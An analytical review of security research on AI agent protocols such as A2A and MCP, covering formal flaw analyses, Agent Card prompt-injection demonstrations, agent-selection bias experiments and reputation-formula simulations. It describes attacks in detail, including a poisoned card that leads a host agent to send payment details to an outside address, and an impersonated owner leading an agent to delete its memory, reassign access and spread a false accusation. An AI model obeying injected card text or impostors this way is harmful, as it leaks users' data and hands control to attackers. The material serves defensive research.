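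Five search runs produced 17 different candidates. The automated check rejected one of them. Human reviewers confirmed 11 of the rest, discarded one as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11/15, or 73.3%. The human reviewers caught all four false positives after the automated check had passed them.

Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of real flaws that a method finds:

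F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With precision (*P*) at 73.3%, F1 is 84.6% only if recall (*R*) is 100%. The reviewers judged only candidates that the pipeline had proposed, so a flaw it missed could not lower the score. The 100% recall therefore doesn't mean that A2ABREAK found every flaw in A2A.

The pipeline probably misses some attacks, because its search can't find one that depends on a transition missing from the state machine it recovered. Lotfi and colleagues ran the first two stages on 14 protocols for which a benchmark already supplied correct state machines. The pipeline recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model matched up labels that differed only in wording.

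For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 received only the specification and the same instructions about what counts as a flaw. In two runs, it proposed nine attacks, and none survived the check, mainly because the rules already prohibited a step in each. This is decent evidence that the map helps, since the same model ran the pipeline's harder stages. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because the pipeline had five search runs to the model's two, and its candidates had already passed filters that the model's had not.

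A complete run of the analysis costs about $41, so anyone can repeat it when the protocol text changes. An earlier project on mobile-phone protocols needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation.

The confirmed flaws vary widely in severity. Some only waste time, such as agents delegating a task in a circle or a paused task having no deadline. One of the most severe exposes conversations, because A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier but has no rule tying that identifier to the client that started the conversation. A rival who learned the identifier of the purchasing agent's conversation could open a task in it and get answers informed by the furniture maker's data. Three other flaws concern identity.

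### Skill claims that nobody attests

Suppose the swindler runs an invoicing agent under his own name, with a properly signed card that lists "detects inflated invoices". The purchasing agent verifies the signature, logs in and sends the month's invoices. The swindler copies the price data and returns an invented report marked "completed". Every message follows the specification, so no software raises an error. The purchasing agent may then forward the invented report to a bookkeeping agent.

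The signature doesn't help, because it covers only who published the card. Ghumare adds that A2A doesn't define what skills mean, so matching a task to an agent requires either a language model or the operator's own routing table. A model that does the matching relies on claims it cannot check.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement linking the skill to the agent's identity, its signing key and a period of validity. A client would have to check this attestation before handing over a sensitive task. They tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches small models for violations of a stated rule. Alloy found a violation with A2A's present protections, but none with the attestation added. The researchers acknowledge that an attestation does not cover what the agent does once it has the job. The client would also have to trust the third party, which somebody has to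 choose and pay.

### Who vouches for the signing key

The second identity flaw lets a swindler sign a card in the accounting firm's name with his own key. The specification leaves open whose keys to accept, so a client can follow every recommendation and still accept the forged card.

The software kits leave this decision to the developer. *Card signing*, a documentation page for the AG2 agent framework, describes a verification function that passes the key's name and address from the header to a routine the developer supplies, then uses whatever key the routine returns. A careful developer will have the routine look up the key in a fixed list rather than download it from the address on the card, as a hasty one would.

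Published advice on this point is uneven. Ghumare says a production verifier fetches the key from the address in the header, which is safe only if the verifier also restricts which addresses it accepts. He does warn that a client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. AGNTCY writes that a signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims, but this is true only if the client has tied the key to that domain. Lotfi and colleagues propose a fix for skill claims that forbids clients to trust key addresses supplied by a card. Applying the same rule to the card's own signature would stop the swindler.

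### How a delegation chain loses the principal

The third identity flaw requires several agents. Suppose the furniture maker's owner asks the purchasing agent to have the August invoices checked against what the company paid. The purchasing agent hires a dishonest invoicing agent, which subcontracts part of the work to an honest payments agent. The payments agent needs to see the company's bank records.

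| Hop | What passes | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to purchasing agent | The task | The owner sent it |
| Purchasing agent to invoicing agent | The task, under the purchasing agent's login | The purchasing agent sent it, but not for whom |
| Invoicing agent to payments agent | Part of the task, under the invoicing agent's login | The invoicing agent sent it, but nothing about the furniture maker |
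| Payments agent to invoicing agent | A pause and a request for access to the bank records | The payments agent sent it |
| Invoicing agent to purchasing agent | A request for access | The invoicing agent sent it, but not which agent needs the access |
| Purchasing agent to owner | A request for access | The purchasing agent sent it |
| Owner to bank | An application for an access token | The owner is asking, but not which agent will use the token |
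| Owner down the chain to payments agent | The token | The token works, but not whether anyone has copied it |

Every login in the table is genuine, but the owner sees a request that seems to come from the purchasing agent. The owner can't tell that it began two hops further down, or whether any agent needs the access at all. The bank recognises its customer but can't judge whether the agent that will use the token should have it. The invoicing agent can save a copy of the token and keep reading the bank records after the job ends.

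To prevent this, A2A advises sending credentials outside the chain, over a channel that the requesting agent controls, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them. But the owner can follow this advice only if they know which agent is asking, and the request has no field to identify it. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the specification's protection of credentials in a chain of several hops.

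The proposed fix is a signed token that travels with the task and names the original principal and each agent in the chain. A request for authorisation would have to include this token, so the owner and the bank could see that the payments agent was requesting access and how the request had reached them. The bank would then issue an access token that worked only at the service that holds the records. The sender would also have to prove possession of the payments agent's private key, so the invoicing agent could not use its copy of the access token.

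Existing internet standards cover each of these parts. Lotfi and colleagues also modelled the chain in TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and steps. Its model checker, which tries every possible order of steps, found a violation under the current rules and none after they added the signed record.

AGNTCY has published a sketch of a similar token but doesn't issue one yet. The sketch includes the user, the agents acting for that user, the task's identifier, an expiry time, the fingerprint of a key, and the permitted action and resource. AGNTCY points out that a server can check whether a request matches a permitted action, but not whether it fits the owner's purpose, because the purpose is written in ordinary prose. For example, the token could allow an agent to read the August bank records, but it couldn't ensure that the agent used them only to check invoices.

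### Replaying the counterexamples

A flaw in a protocol's text may do no harm if programmers have added the missing check to their software. In *AgentRFC*, published in March, Zheng and Zhang (2026) set out to test this by replaying attacks from a model against real software.

They studied five protocols, including A2A and MCP, and wrote down 11 principles that they believe any agent protocol should satisfy. One is that delegation must not enlarge authority. If agent *A* delegates to agent *B*, then

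powers delegated by *A* to *B* ⊆ powers originally granted to *A*.

A purchasing agent that may only read invoices should not be able to give the invoicing agent the power to pay them.

Like A2ABREAK, their pipeline extracts rules from the text, but it then translates them into TLA+. A model checker explores every state a small version of the system can reach, typically with two or three agents. When a principle fails, the checker prints the steps that led there. An adapter converts each step into a call to the protocol's actual software, and a test checks whether the software ends up in the forbidden state. A counterexample from a small model is valid, but finding none doesn't prove a larger system is safe.

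In the analysis of the protocol texts, 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle failed. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on real software and confirmed violations there, but they call this testing preliminary and withheld details while they were still notifying developers.

Zheng and Zhang also label each principle by its basis in the protocol's text, which makes the failures easier to interpret. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, and the reference software did no sanitising, so it breaks the standard. A2A's text sets no limit on delegated authority, so its failure on that principle means only that it lacks a rule Zheng and Zhang think it should have.

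In June, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 80 tests. This time, 35 of the 55 checks failed in the specifications. Software tests confirmed 12 of these failures, and the other 23 are findings about the specifications only. A2A failed in both its specification and its software on delegation, user consent, audit records and credential withdrawal. However, the A2A software tested was version 0.3.25, which predates the 1.0 text that Lotfi and colleagues analysed.

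The June study passes A2A on identity binding and "capability attestation", which seems to contradict A2ABREAK. The definitions in *AgentRFC* may explain why. Identity requires that no unauthenticated party can act, and attestation requires a cryptographic tie between a list of capabilities and the agent that declares it. A2A's logins and signed cards can meet both requirements even if the skill list is false and the owner's identity is lost at the first hop.

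These verdicts are also less stable than they look in a pass/fail grid. In March, Zheng and Zhang wrote that no protocol provided the cryptographic tie and ranked the specification of another protocol, ANP, as the least mature of the five. By June, ANP had the strongest built-in security mechanisms in the study. Both the protocols and the set of documents that analysts read change quickly.

### Protocols in combination

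Agents often use several protocols at once. The purchasing agent might fetch supplier data through MCP and hand work to other agents through A2A. A program called a bridge would carry information between the two protocols. Zheng and colleagues modelled such pairs of protocols by joining their state machines and adding the bridge's steps.

In the main example, a tool returns text with hidden instructions, and the bridge passes it on as part of an A2A task. An agent further along then gains more authority than anyone granted it. The logs of the two protocols don't fully record what happened, because the bridge sits outside both. An analyst who studied either protocol alone would not see the whole attack.

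*AgentRFC* had found violations of 20 out of 21 security properties across five combinations. The June study found violations of 30 out of 43 across eight. The June list includes 12 positive controls, such as a check that the bridge doesn't create logins out of nothing, so the fall from 95% to 70% doesn't mean that combinations became safer. If all 12 controls held, as controls should, 30 of the other 31 properties failed. A failure rate that close to 100% is little help in identifying the most dangerous combinations, and mainly shows that nobody has written security rules for bridges.

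The combination of ANP with A2A matters most for identity because ANP verifies agents through decentralised identifiers. This was the only security-relevant control in the study that a specification assigned to someone and the software enforced. Three of the four properties still failed when Zheng and colleagues joined ANP to A2A. An agent can prove its identity and still receive or pass on more authority than it should have.

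### Compliant attackers and network attackers

Protocol analysts have traditionally assumed a different opponent, the Dolev–Yao attacker, which controls the network. It can read, block, alter and replay any message or make up new ones, but it can't break the cryptography. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) explains that ProVerif and Tamarin, two prominent programs for verifying security protocols, both assume this attacker and allow any number of simultaneous sessions.

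In the invoicing market, a network attacker might record the purchasing agent's payment message and resend it. The compliant attacker is the invoicing agent, which has logged in properly and received the invoices from the buyer. Even with proof that no outsider can forge or alter a message, the invoicing agent could still keep its copy of the bank token. A2ABREAK, by contrast, assumes that connections are secure, so it would miss a fault in the encryption that protects them.

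Lotfi and colleagues give this difference as their reason for not using ProVerif and similar tools. But analysts can combine the two attackers. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, used Tamarin to study x402 and three other payment protocols. Their attacker controls the network, and they also don't trust the buyer's agent, which may choose the wrong service, change an order or repeat a request. A typical property in their analysis has the form

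effect at time *i* ⇒ matching requirement met at some earlier time *j* < *i*.

For instance, a seller delivers a service only after payment for that service has settled. Jiang and colleagues checked 86 cases, of which 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration and 40 were new findings. They backed ten representative findings with working demonstrations, checks of the software kits or step-by-step traces.

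Zheng and Zhang also start with a network attacker, but theirs can also plant instructions in text that a language model will read, inflate a list of capabilities, and pass on more authority than an agent received. Because the papers assume such different attackers, readers can't rank protocols by comparing 11 flaws in one paper with 33 or 40 in another.

### Whether an open standard should settle these matters

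A2A's designers left much of this open on purpose. AGNTCY quotes the specification as leaving authorisation boundaries to each agent's own model. A later draft assigns the meaning of an authorisation to the implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol. There is a good case for this, since companies already run different login systems and a bank needs stricter rules than a hobbyist. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a guide from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, attributes the critical risks to the way people implement and use A2A rather than to the protocol. Other bodies may supply the missing parts. A July draft from the IETF (2026), which sets many internet standards, describes how to combine existing mechanisms to authenticate and authorise agents.

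When the specification vaguely leaves a matter to implementers, Lotfi and colleagues do not treat the omission as intentional. Their count of 11 flaws depends partly on this rule. A reader who considers the omissions deliberate might reclassify several of the flaws as design choices, although the attacks would work just as well.

The objection is stronger when one deployer can close the gap alone. It is fairly strong for signing keys, because the furniture maker can keep its own list of accepted keys without anyone's cooperation. One deployer can't fix the delegation chain alone, because the purchasing agent can't recover a record that the invoicing agent has dropped, and a bank can't read a token in an unfamiliar format. Every participant has to support the same mechanism, and a protocol exists to establish one. AGNTCY accepts that the boundary is deliberate but still calls for a common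 format for task authorisation. Skill attestations fall in between, since a buyer can insist on them but will find few sellers who have them until buyers and sellers agree on examiners.

Leaving security to deployers also assumes that they have the tools for it. Zheng and colleagues traced responsibility in four protocols and counted 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification made somebody responsible for a control, but the software kit had no mechanism to enforce it. Deployers may have written their own mechanisms, but they would have had to notice the gap first.

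Lotfi and colleagues reported two flaws, the loss of the principal and the unprotected conversations, to A2A's maintainers and proposed repairs. A2A's technical steering committee replied and is working with them on changes to the specification. Lotfi and colleagues don't say whether the committee has accepted either repair.

### Frequency, harm and gullibility

None of these analyses counts victims. A2ABREAK shows that a dishonest invoicing agent could collect a bank token. It doesn't show how many A2A tasks pass through three or more agents, or how often owners approve such requests without asking questions. Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of prevalence.

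The counts also give every flaw the same weight. A stolen bank token and a task that stays paused forever each add one to the total of 11. To rank the flaws, an analyst would need to know what data and money move through A2A in practice, which can't be learned from the specification.

Gullibility is even harder to measure from a protocol's text. In a state machine, choosing an agent is a single transition that is available whatever the card contains. In a real purchase, a language model reads the card and decides whether to hire the agent. Given a $20 fraud expert with no history, one model might send a trial batch first, while another might hire it because of a confident description. Zheng and colleagues model what happens to the protocol after such text has influenced an agent, but they don't model the language model itself. Measuring how often a false card succeeds requires showing one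 to running agents.

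## What attacks on running agents demonstrate

A conventional program only stores the description from an Agent Card in a field, but a purchasing agent puts it into a language model's context, the text the model works from, along with the operator's instructions and the user's request. The model can't reliably distinguish information from instructions in that text, so whoever writes a seller's description has some influence over the purchasing agent before anyone hires the seller.

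An agent's description can sway a model's choice of agent, as advertising does, or it can contain a command that the model obeys, which security researchers call prompt injection. The two can be hard to tell apart. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, found a public card for a cryptocurrency analysis agent that claims 94.7% accuracy and adds that the agent "should be the top recommendation". The wording reads like marketing, but a model choosing an agent could take it as an instruction. Two reviewers labelled the card malicious, and neither gave that label to any other of the 310 public cards.

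### A currency question and a hotel booking

In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant from the security company's SpiderLabs team built a host agent, which takes a user's request and picks another agent to handle it. He gave it four dummy agents, all on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies and the fourth was the attacker's. The attacker's card included a claim that its agent did everything well and an instruction to the host always to choose it. When the consultant asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the host chose the attacker's agent over the currency converter.

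The model's printed reasoning shows that it hadn't misunderstood the question. It identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, then picked the attacker's because the card promised versatility and priority. (Printed reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives a model's choice, but here it fits the result.)

LevelBlue doesn't name the model or say how many times the consultant ran the test. According to the post's title, the attack can "win" all the tasks, but the post shows only one. The card contained both a boast and an order, so the test can't show which of them worked. The test did include an honest rival that was clearly better suited to the job.

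An attacker who wins the job also gets the data that comes with it. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, from March 2026, shows that an attacker can get the data without waiting for the host agent to delegate the job. Keysight, which sells network-testing products, simulated a hotel booking. The host agent had the guest's name, travel dates and payment card details, and it could send data to web addresses, run code and delegate tasks. It had already collected the agent cards of remote agents. When the booking arrived, it gave its model the request, all the stored agent cards and the list of tools.

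The description in the hotel agent's card contained instructions. The model followed them and planned to send the full booking, including the payment details, to an outside address before delegating the task to the hotel agent. The host carried out the plan. A guest could receive a normal booking and never notice the theft.

Because the host gave the model every stored card, a poisoned card might affect jobs for which its own agent was unsuitable, but Keysight describes only the case where the card belongs to the booking agent. It doesn't name the model or say how many trials it ran. The post also promotes a Keysight product that simulates the attack, so the company has more reason to publish a scenario that works than ones that failed.

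### Whether a signature would have helped

Neither company describes a test with signed cards. The effect of a signature would depend on who wrote the false text and who held the signing key.

| Who writes the false card | Does the signature verify? | Does checking it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler, under his own name | Yes | No |
| A swindler, in the accounting firm's name | Yes, with the swindler's key | Only if the buyer has a list of accepted keys |
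| An intruder on the firm's server, without the firm's key | No | Yes, if the buyer also refuses unsigned cards |
| An intruder who also has the firm's key | Yes | No |

Keysight's malicious agent publishes its own card, so the attack would have worked just as well with a signed card. LevelBlue imagines either an intruder who has taken over an existing agent or a new agent that someone has added to the host's list. A signature wouldn't stop the new agent, and it would stop the intruder only if the owner kept the signing key off the compromised machine.

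A restriction on the host's tools would have been more useful against Keysight's attack. If ordinary code had let payment details go only to approved addresses, the host would have blocked the transfer even if the model followed the malicious instruction.

### Two providers with the same name

Names can also mislead a client when no one has hidden an instruction. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares MCP, A2A, ANP and a fourth protocol, Agora. Most of the comparison consists of expert risk ratings, but it includes one experiment that measures how often a call goes to the wrong provider.

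The researchers connected an MCP client to two servers, an honest payment provider and an attacker. Both offered a payment tool with the same name. The client had to authorise a payment through the honest provider, and any call that reached the attacker counted as a violation. The researchers ran each condition 100 times.

| How the client chooses | Condition | Calls to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
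| First match in a fixed list | Honest provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a fixed list | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the honest provider first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Honest provider's description has the signs of trust | 0 of 100 |
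| Best match between task and description | Attacker's description has the signs of trust | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Attacker has copied the description | 52 of 100 |

The rates of 0 and 100% follow from the selection rules. Once the attacker is first in the list, a client that takes the first match will choose it every time, so the other 99 trials add almost no information. The 52% is about what a coin toss would give, since 100 fair tosses usually produce between 40 and 60 heads. The experiment shows that nothing else in the tested system caught the mistake. To estimate how often real payments are misdirected, researchers would also need to know how often tool names collide and which selection rules clients use.

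Random choice would be a poor defence against an attacker with several identities. If the attacker registers *m* exact copies of one honest provider and the client chooses among them all at random, then

chance of choosing the attacker = *m*/(*m* + 1).

The attacker has a 50% chance with one copy and a 90% chance with nine. Anbiaee and colleagues tested only one copy, but registering more would be an ordinary Sybil attack.

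They limit the experiment to MCP because the other protocols mainly connect agents with one another rather than with tools. However, they note in their risk ratings that A2A has no way to make agent names globally unique. A purchasing agent that searches a catalogue for the accounting firm by name could therefore face a similar choice. They propose making the provider's identity part of the tool's identity, with a cryptographic signature to prove it, but leave that for future work.

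### How wording affects the choice

The clients in that experiment chose by fixed rules. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had language models choose instead. They wrote 106 flight-booking requests with a model's help, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose an agent for each request from a list of cards. The list included competing versions of an air-ticketing agent's card, and the researchers changed one feature at a time.

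| Difference between the cards | Preferred card | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One name three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description pasted three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One description positive, the other negative | Positive description | About 98% |
| Both descriptions similar in tone | Slightly more positive description | 84% |

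The result for longer descriptions is the most worrying because the extra text contained no new information. In the remaining 10.4% of cases, the models chose the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, and never the ticketing agent with the ordinary description. A swindler who copied the accounting firm's card and pasted its description three times might get most of the firm's work without making any new claim about skill.

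The 84% figure, for descriptions of similar tone, reflects a real market better than the 98% figure, because few sellers would publish a negative description of themselves.

These results show biases in how the models choose between cards, but not how readily a model believes a lie. Qiao and colleagues don't report a trial with two identical cards or the order in which the models saw the cards, so a habit of choosing the first card could have affected the percentages. If the order stayed the same, that habit can't explain both of the first two results, because the original card beat the copy with a longer name but lost to the copy with a longer description. Both models are older, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

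*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested false identities more directly, using sample systems from the A2A project that cover travel, healthcare and finance. In its spoofing test, an agent has to find one genuine card among ten subtly altered copies, and the attack succeeds if the agent chooses wrongly.

An agent that guessed at random would fail 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time, so a high failure rate may show only that the agent had no way to recognise the genuine card. A purchasing agent that has never heard of the accounting firm can't tell the firm's real web address from a plausible invented one, however carefully it reads. A more informative test would give the agent the correct domain or public key in advance and measure whether the agent used it.

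Li and colleagues also test "capability cloaking", in which an agent does more than its card lists. They place one such agent in an otherwise honest system and measure how much worse the system does on ordinary tasks than a fully honest one, which is a strength of the design. They report that several of their six attacks succeeded every time, but the six include ways to overload a system and steal files, so this result doesn't measure how often false identities succeed.

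### Posing as an agent's owner

An agent also has to recognise the person it works for. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested this with agents that ran continuously and had email accounts, stored memories and command-line access. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, mostly through the chat service Discord.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then switched to the display name "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. This failed because every Discord account has a permanent ID number, and Ash noticed that this one wasn't Chris's.

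The researcher next opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals, and it took the name and tone of the messages as evidence that it was talking to Chris. It complied with a request to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, settings and records of past conversations, accepted a new name and reassigned administrative access.

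The account ID number that exposed the impostor hadn't changed and was still available in the private channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's permanent instructions so that it can check the number in every channel. For agents that communicate through A2A, the login attached to each request serves the same purpose, but it won't help if the model identifies the sender by what the message says.

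An owner's instruction can override nearly everything else. In another case, Ash spent more than an hour promising a researcher that it would leave the server, but when its real owner, Chris, told it to stay, it complied at once. Anyone who successfully poses as the owner gets the same control over the agent.

After the two weeks, Shapira posed as Chris and falsely told Ash that a named person was planning violence, asking it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several people in the project were asking Shapira about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on a social network for agents, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

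An attacker can also change a document after an agent has accepted it. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the text, later added rules that led Ash to remove people from the server and try to get other agents to shut down. An Agent Card creates a similar risk if a host checks it once and then keeps fetching new versions without checking them.

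Shapira and colleagues present these as case studies and are unusually open about failed attempts. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one found the private-channel method. The team didn't record every failure, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Ash ran on the model Kimi K2.5. Two other agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but the paper doesn't report the same impersonation test on them. The strongest evidence is that the same false name failed in one channel and worked in the other.

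### From one success to a success rate

One success proves that an attack can work. It says very little about how often. If an attacker makes one attempt and it succeeds, the usual 95% standard rules out only success rates below 5%. Even that is too generous if the attacker tried several times and published the attempt that worked. An attack with a 5% success rate has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. A measurement therefore needs a fixed number of attempts and a report on all of them.

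About 100 independent purchases per condition would give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The purchases should differ, because repeating the same currency question 100 times would mostly measure how consistently a model answers it. Qiao and colleagues used 106 requests, a reasonable number for such a test, though all of them concern flights.

A test also needs several models and several sets of instructions. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues asked nine models to screen the same 260 manipulated cards, the worst model caught 25.8% of them and the best caught 92.3%. Spotting a suspicious card is a different task from choosing a seller, but such a wide range is a reason not to generalise from one unnamed model.

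The wording of the operator's instructions can matter as much. Qiao and colleagues hid a command in a web page and asked an agent to summarise the page, with 50 runs per condition. The command changed the agent's behaviour in 90% of runs with no special protection, and in 100% when the agent's instructions listed what it must not do. Adding a specific step for how to respond cut the rate to 4%. A vendor could honestly report any of these figures as the attack's success rate against "an AI agent".

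A researcher could turn LevelBlue's demonstration into a measurement by having the purchasing agent choose between an honest and a dishonest invoicing agent in every trial. The dishonest agent's card would come in four versions: a plain description, a boast, a command to choose it, and a boast with a command. The plain version would show how often the purchasing agent chooses the dishonest one without a boast or command. Comparing the other three versions with this baseline would separate the effect of advertising from that of prompt injection. The researcher should also shuffle the order of the cards, since Anbiaee and colleagues showed that order alone can decide the outcome.

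The outcome should be a harm to the buyer, such as sending the invoices to the dishonest agent. For Keysight's attack, the outcome would be payment details reaching the wrong address, and the control would be the same booking with a harmless card. The researcher should also count how often the agent turns away the honest seller or fails to complete the purchase.

Optional security can make a protocol look better or worse than it is. Louck, Stulman and Dvir, in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), tested an agent protocol called ACP and found that data leaked and integrity checks failed when its settings were not strict. Partly for this reason, a test of signed cards should compare a host that ignores signatures, one that accepts any valid signature, and one that accepts only signatures from keys on its own list.

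A test should also vary what does the checking. Ordinary code can reject a card before the model sees it, or pass the card on with a note that the signature is valid. The note might make things worse if the model takes "valid signature" as support for everything on the card, including the boast. None of these studies reports testing this.

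## What scripted cheaters reveal about trust formulas

Each attack on running agents targets a single choice. A reputation takes many deals to build, so testing one requires a whole market that runs for months. Between about 2002 and 2013, researchers built such markets in software and filled them with cheaters that followed short scripts to test trust formulas, the rules that turn a seller's past results into a prediction. This work predates language-model agents, and the simulated buyers are a few lines of code that compute a score and pick a seller. The formulas are still obvious candidates for turning raw ratings, such as those in ERC-8004, into a score.

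### The Beta formula

Suppose an invoicing agent has done *r* jobs honestly and cheated on *s* others. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used probability theory to estimate how likely it is to do the next job honestly. Before the first job, the formula treats every rate of honesty from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the weight of each possible rate *p* is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*, a curve known as a beta distribution. The average of that distribution is the score:

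score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer scores 1/2, as if everyone started with one good job and one bad one. After seven good jobs and one bad one, an agent scores 8/10.

Suppose the swindler's agent checks 20 small batches honestly at $20 each. Its score is 21/22, or about 0.955. It then wins a $2,000 contract, takes the money and delivers nothing. This one bad outcome lowers its score to 21/23, or about 0.913. The fraud brought in five times as much as all the honest jobs combined. The swindler still ranks above an honest agent with eight perfect jobs, which scores 0.9.

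The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that jobs are independent and that the chance of honesty is the same on each one. The swindler chooses which jobs to cheat on. His score is a fair estimate of how often he is honest, but the buyer of a $2,000 contract needs to know how he behaves when that much money is at stake.

He can also keep going. If buyers accept any seller with a score of at least 0.9, then (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2) ≥ 0.9 gives

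*r* ≥ 9*s* + 8.

The first fraud requires 17 small honest jobs if he wants to stay above the line, and every later fraud requires only nine more.

Jøsang and Ismail describe a case of this kind of cheating, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales, and the sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious. The 2002 design lets a market give more weight to feedback on larger deals. If each $20 counts as one unit, the $2,000 fraud adds 100 to *s*, and the score drops to 21/122, or about 0.17.

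The weights warn the next buyer but not the first victim, who saw a score of 0.955 with or without them. A swindler with a score of 0.17 can also register under a new identity and get 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail assumed that nobody could change identity, but agents in an open registry can.

Their design also includes a forgetting factor, which shrinks old feedback a little each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a long honest record counts as at most 10 good jobs, for a top score of 11/12, or 0.917. One fraud then cuts the score to 0.833, a bigger drop than without forgetting. But the fraud's weight also shrinks over time, and after 16 more small honest jobs the score is above 0.9 again.

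### A market with 250 smart cheaters

Designers usually tested their formulas against sellers that cheated at random, with a fixed probability. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) used sellers that cheated tactically instead.

Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 1,000 products. Of its 750 sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated on half their sales at random, and 250 used the tactic under test. All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and an honest seller kept 25% of that price after costs. A buyer paid at once and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated. Every 100 days, each buyer and each honest seller had a 5% chance of leaving, and a newcomer replaced anyone who left. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days, and the results cover the second half, after sales had settled.

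The set-up favoured the formulas in that buyers always reported their experiences truthfully and, in systems that used other buyers' reports, each buyer received all of them.

Kerr and Cohen tested five systems:

- In Tran and Cohen's system, a buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- The Beta system pools all buyers' reports, here without weights for deal size.
- TRAVOS uses the same kind of estimate, but a buyer relies on its own experience if it has enough, and otherwise discounts each reporter by that reporter's past accuracy.
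- Yu and Singh's system keeps evidence of honesty, evidence of cheating and lack of evidence apart.
- Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen had designed themselves, gives each seller a stock of trust units. The market operator locks up some of them for every sale, in proportion to its value, and the seller forfeits them if it cheats.

The attackers used only ordinary sales and new accounts. In the many-accounts attack, a seller delivers honestly but offers the same goods under many names, so it wins most sales when buyers pick at random among equally rated sellers. In the delay attack, the seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for the next 15 before the complaints arrive, and then opens new accounts. In the re-entry attack, the seller cheats from the first day and keeps replacing its accounts. In the unequal-deals attack, the seller cheats on large sales and makes enough honest small ones to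 look respectable.

The table gives the average cheater's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means cheating paid better.

| System | Random cheating | Many accounts | Delay | Re-entry | Unequal deals | All except many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 332 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 307 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 288 |
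| TRAVOS | 58 | 318 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 492 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 521 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 578 |

Four of the five systems pass the usual test in the first column, but all five fail against re-entry, partly because a re-entry attacker never intends to deliver and can therefore offer every product in the market. Buyers waste their trial purchases on it and rarely find out which sellers are honest. When they do catch a cheat, its owner has already abandoned the account, so learning to avoid it doesn't help them.

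The delay attack did badly against Beta and TRAVOS. It worked at first, but by the time the cheaters came back under new names, buyers had found sellers they trusted and preferred those sellers to newcomers. Friedman and Resnick had shown that this suspicion of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely.

TRAVOS was designed as an improvement on Beta, but it did worse than Beta against all of these tactics. Kerr and Cohen attribute this to its caution about other buyers' reports. All the reports were true, so the caution only delayed useful warnings, and buyers with enough experience of a seller ignored the warnings altogether. TRAVOS might well do better than Beta in a market full of false reports.

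The last column most undermines the idea of protecting a market by keeping its formula secret. The attackers did not know which system was in use. They ran the tactics side by side in separate accounts, and the failed tactics left only dormant accounts, which cost nothing. (Kerr and Cohen left out the many-accounts attack because it would have swamped the rest.) A substantial registration fee would make running tactics side by side much less attractive.

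### How far the percentages travel

The size of the cheaters' advantage depends heavily on the 25% margin. A re-entry attacker delivers nothing and keeps the whole price, so

relative profit = relative sales/honest seller's margin.

Under Beta, re-entry attackers sold 57% as much as honest sellers. Dividing that by honest sellers' 25% margin gives the 229% in the table, apart from rounding. Buyers in the model ignore sellers' costs, so changing the margin wouldn't change sales. If honest sellers kept 60% of the price, the same attackers would earn about 95% as much as honest sellers, and cheating would no longer pay. Software services often have high margins, which makes simple non-delivery less tempting. But the simulation leaves out other ways an invoicing agent can profit from cheating, such as selling the buyer's data or taking a bribe to approve an inflated invoice.

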